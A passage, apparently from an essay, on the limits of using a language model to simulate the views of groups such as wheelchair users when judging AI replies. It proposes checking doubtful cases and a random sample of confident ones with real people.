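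Even a reader who cares only about good rules, and not about permission, should worry about relying on simulated groups, because a thousand answers from one model share its mistakes and may deserve little more weight than one. The model's answers also can't draw on what has happened since its training ended or what nobody has written down. If employers began using a new kind of online test last month that rejects wheelchair users, the applicants would know before any model's training data included it.

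Prediction can still be useful despite these objections. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson allow that simulation may be justified despite its drawbacks when taking part would harm real people, or when it supplements what people say rather than replacing it. A developer with 10,000 replies to check cannot show them all to Joan. The developer could have a model predict which replies wheelchair users would object to, and ask real wheelchair users about the doubtful cases. It should also ask them about a random sample of the replies the model rated acceptable with high confidence, since the fourth-floor reply might well be among those.
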